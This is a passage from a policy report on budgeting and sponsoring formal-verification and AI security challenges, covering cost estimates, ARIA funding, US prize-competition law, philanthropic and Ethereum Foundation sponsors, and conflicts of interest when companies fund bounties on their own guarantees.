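|---|---|---|---|---|---|
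| Sets of specified programs | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One deployed system | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Gatekeepers in simulators | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bounties | 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Builders and attackers | 0 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For sets of programs, the main cost is people's time. If each of 50 repositories takes three days to specify and three more for someone else to check, the work costs £300,000. On a £1 million budget, that leaves £500,000 for prizes and £200,000 for running the checkers and settling disputes. The £10 million version allows eight days for each repository, because larger programs with properties that hold over time are harder to specify. A £50 million prize fund would be a poor use of money because the proofs are so cheap.

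Verifying a deployed system needs the most upkeep. The £1.5 million in the table would pay one or two specialists to repair proofs for five years. The judging money covers reviewers and the maintainers' time. With £50 million, a sponsor could spend £3 million on each of 15 programs and £5 million on attackers. Finding 15 willing groups of maintainers could be harder than finding the money.

A small gatekeeper contest could use an existing open-source grid simulator and spend about £300,000 on held-out versions of it. The £10 million version would spend about £3 million on simulators and operators' data and £1 million on equipment for the final. Trials at working sites would cost much more because they need insurance and backup staff. ARIA once planned about £13 million for two rounds of application projects, so £50 million looks like enough for a few such trials, though nobody has tested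 that.

For one guarantee, £1 million would cover a reserve of £600,000, fees of £5,000 for each of 50 documented failed attacks, and £150,000 for judges. Ten guarantees would need a reserve of £6 million. If each has a 30% chance of containing a flaw, and attackers find every flaw, the expected payout is £1.8 million. Holding a smaller reserve, as an insurer does, would be risky if all ten guarantees depend on the same proof checker, because one bug could break them all on the same day. In that case, the sponsor should either hold the full £6 million or state a limit on the total payout in the rules.

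In ARIA's format, a £3 million award spread over seven cycles gives each building team about £430,000 per cycle. An attacking team that costs £2.5 million over the same seven cycles and covers four systems adds about £90,000 per system per cycle. Building and attacking two systems for one cycle would therefore cost slightly more than £1 million, so a £1 million budget would leave nothing for prizes. With £50 million, a sponsor could fund twelve building teams and three attacking teams for £43.5 million, leaving £6.5 million for everything else.

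Judging may cost more than these tables suggest. Zhang and colleagues used two AI tools to try to repair the flaws from DARPA's final, and running them cost $120 for one and $222 for the other. Experts then needed a person-week to check each tool's patches, which would cost about £5,000 per tool at the rate assumed here. The review was necessary because 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's passed every automatic test but were wrong. Machine-checked proofs would remove some of this work, but people would still have to read the specifications.

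### ARIA

ARIA is the most likely sponsor, since it already funds a building-and-attacking programme and an open arena. It pays the full cost of its projects and plans to accept new cybersecurity proposals until early 2027. ARIA normally requires more than half of a project's spending and staff time to be in Britain, although it can make exceptions for uniquely qualified teams. The Arena's prizes don't have this requirement, so ARIA could use prizes to reach foreign teams and grants to build expertise in Britain.

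A £50 million challenge is probably too large for ARIA to add to its current work. ARIA's entire Scaling Trust programme has a budget of nearly £50 million, which has to cover research and tools as well as the Arena.

### US agencies and the prize laws

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* cites an estimate that federal agencies have held nearly 1,000 prize competitions since 2010. An earlier edition counted more than 840, with over $280 million in prize money, or about $330,000 per competition on average. A $10 million challenge would therefore be unusually large.

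The general law, 15 U.S.C. 3719, applies to every agency in the executive branch. The text in the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section has several rules that matter here:

- The head of the agency has to approve any competition that awards more than $1 million.
- For a prize above $50 million, the agency has to notify two committees of Congress and wait 30 days.
- The agency can't announce a prize until it has all the prize money, or a written commitment from a donor or a state or local government. The same applies to any later increase.
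- Cash prizes can go only to US-based companies, US citizens and permanent residents.
- The government gets no rights to an entrant's work without written consent.

These rules allow a large challenge, but some would affect its design. A long-shot prize would be difficult because the agency has to secure the full amount first. The rule on US winners would exclude much of the world's expertise in formal verification. The terms would also have to include consent to publish specifications and proofs, or outsiders might be unable to check the winning guarantee.

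The Defense Department, which includes DARPA, has a separate prize law, 10 U.S.C. 4025, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to approve any competition that awards more than $2 million in cash, or any prize worth more than $20 million. Congress doubled both thresholds in December 2025, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes. An amendment in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) would drop the $2 million threshold, but it had not become law as of November.

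This law has no rule about the winners' nationality, which matters because DARPA's winning team in 2025 included members from two South Korean universities. It also lets the department award a contract as a prize, which could pay for years of upkeep. The main restriction is that the work must have a possible military use or improve how the department buys technology. Verified software would easily qualify, but a gatekeeper for a city's water supply might need a more careful argument.

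The AI Grand Challenges Act, which would put the National Science Foundation in charge of AI prizes, has made little progress. FedScoop reports that the first version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance in either chamber. Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in February 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists the House bill as still in committee, and FYI's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists no Senate action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

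Even if it passed, the bill would provide no money, according to Congress.wiki (2026). The foundation can already run prizes under existing law, so the obstacle is the budget. Federal research funding is set to fall overall in 2027, even as the government promises $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A challenge would have a better chance of funding if its backers presented it as part of that AI effort. Another route is NSF's X-Labs, which has invited proposals from teams that work on AI for physical systems. It funds teams instead of offering prizes, but it could suit the early work on gatekeepers.

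### Philanthropies and the Ethereum Foundation

A philanthropy has more freedom than a government agency and can pay foreign teams, support a project for many years, and fund work that produces no exciting announcement, such as reading specifications. The Simons Foundation already helps pay for similar reading of AI-produced mathematics. The $100,000 prize for estimating a neural network's output shows that even a small sponsor can run a contest when a computer does the scoring. For a challenge of £10 million or more, several philanthropies would probably have to pool their money, with one organisation in charge of the rules.

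The Ethereum Foundation is a natural sponsor for bounties and specified mathematical problems. It depends on cryptographic proofs being secure, so it has a reason to pay for disproofs as well as proofs, as it does with the $1 million Proximity Prize. Entrants to its better.codes challenge bring their own AI agents, which saves the foundation most of the computing bill but favours people who can afford expensive models. Its interests centre on blockchains, though, so it has few reasons to pay for work on other problems, such as making the power grid safer.

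### When a company pays to test its own claims

AI companies have the most money and can donate model credits, which cost them less than the list price. They would also gain from a result that made their own systems look safe. If a company offers $50,000 for breaking its guarantee, but a serious attack is only worth trying for more than $500,000, hardly anybody will make a serious attempt, and the company can truthfully announce that nobody has broken the guarantee. The company also keeps the reward money whenever the judges reject a report.

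The simplest protection is for the company to pay a fixed sum to an independent organisation before the contest starts. That organisation would choose the judges, set the reward and publish every accepted attack. Any unspent money should go to the next round rather than back to the company, so that the company has no financial reason to want attacks rejected.

The U.S. Code's rules for civilian prizes only partly cover conflicts of interest in a bounty for breaking a company's guarantee. Agencies may not give donors special treatment, and a judge may not work for a registered entrant or have a financial interest in one. But the entrants in a bounty are the attackers, and the company whose guarantee is under attack might only be a donor, so the rule on entrants would not clearly stop one of its employees from judging. A sponsor should explicitly ban the company's employees from judging and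 extend the ban to recent employees, shareholders and close competitors.

Donated credits create a milder conflict, because entrants may choose a donor's model only because it is free. This effect seems to have been limited in the AI Cyber Challenge. Google gave as much as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet none of its models was among any team's three most used, according to Carney's slides. Still, a list of the models that winners used most is good advertising. In a contest to test a company's own guarantee, the company could also give attackers a model that refuses to help them. Cash, or credits that work with any company's models, would avoid both problems.
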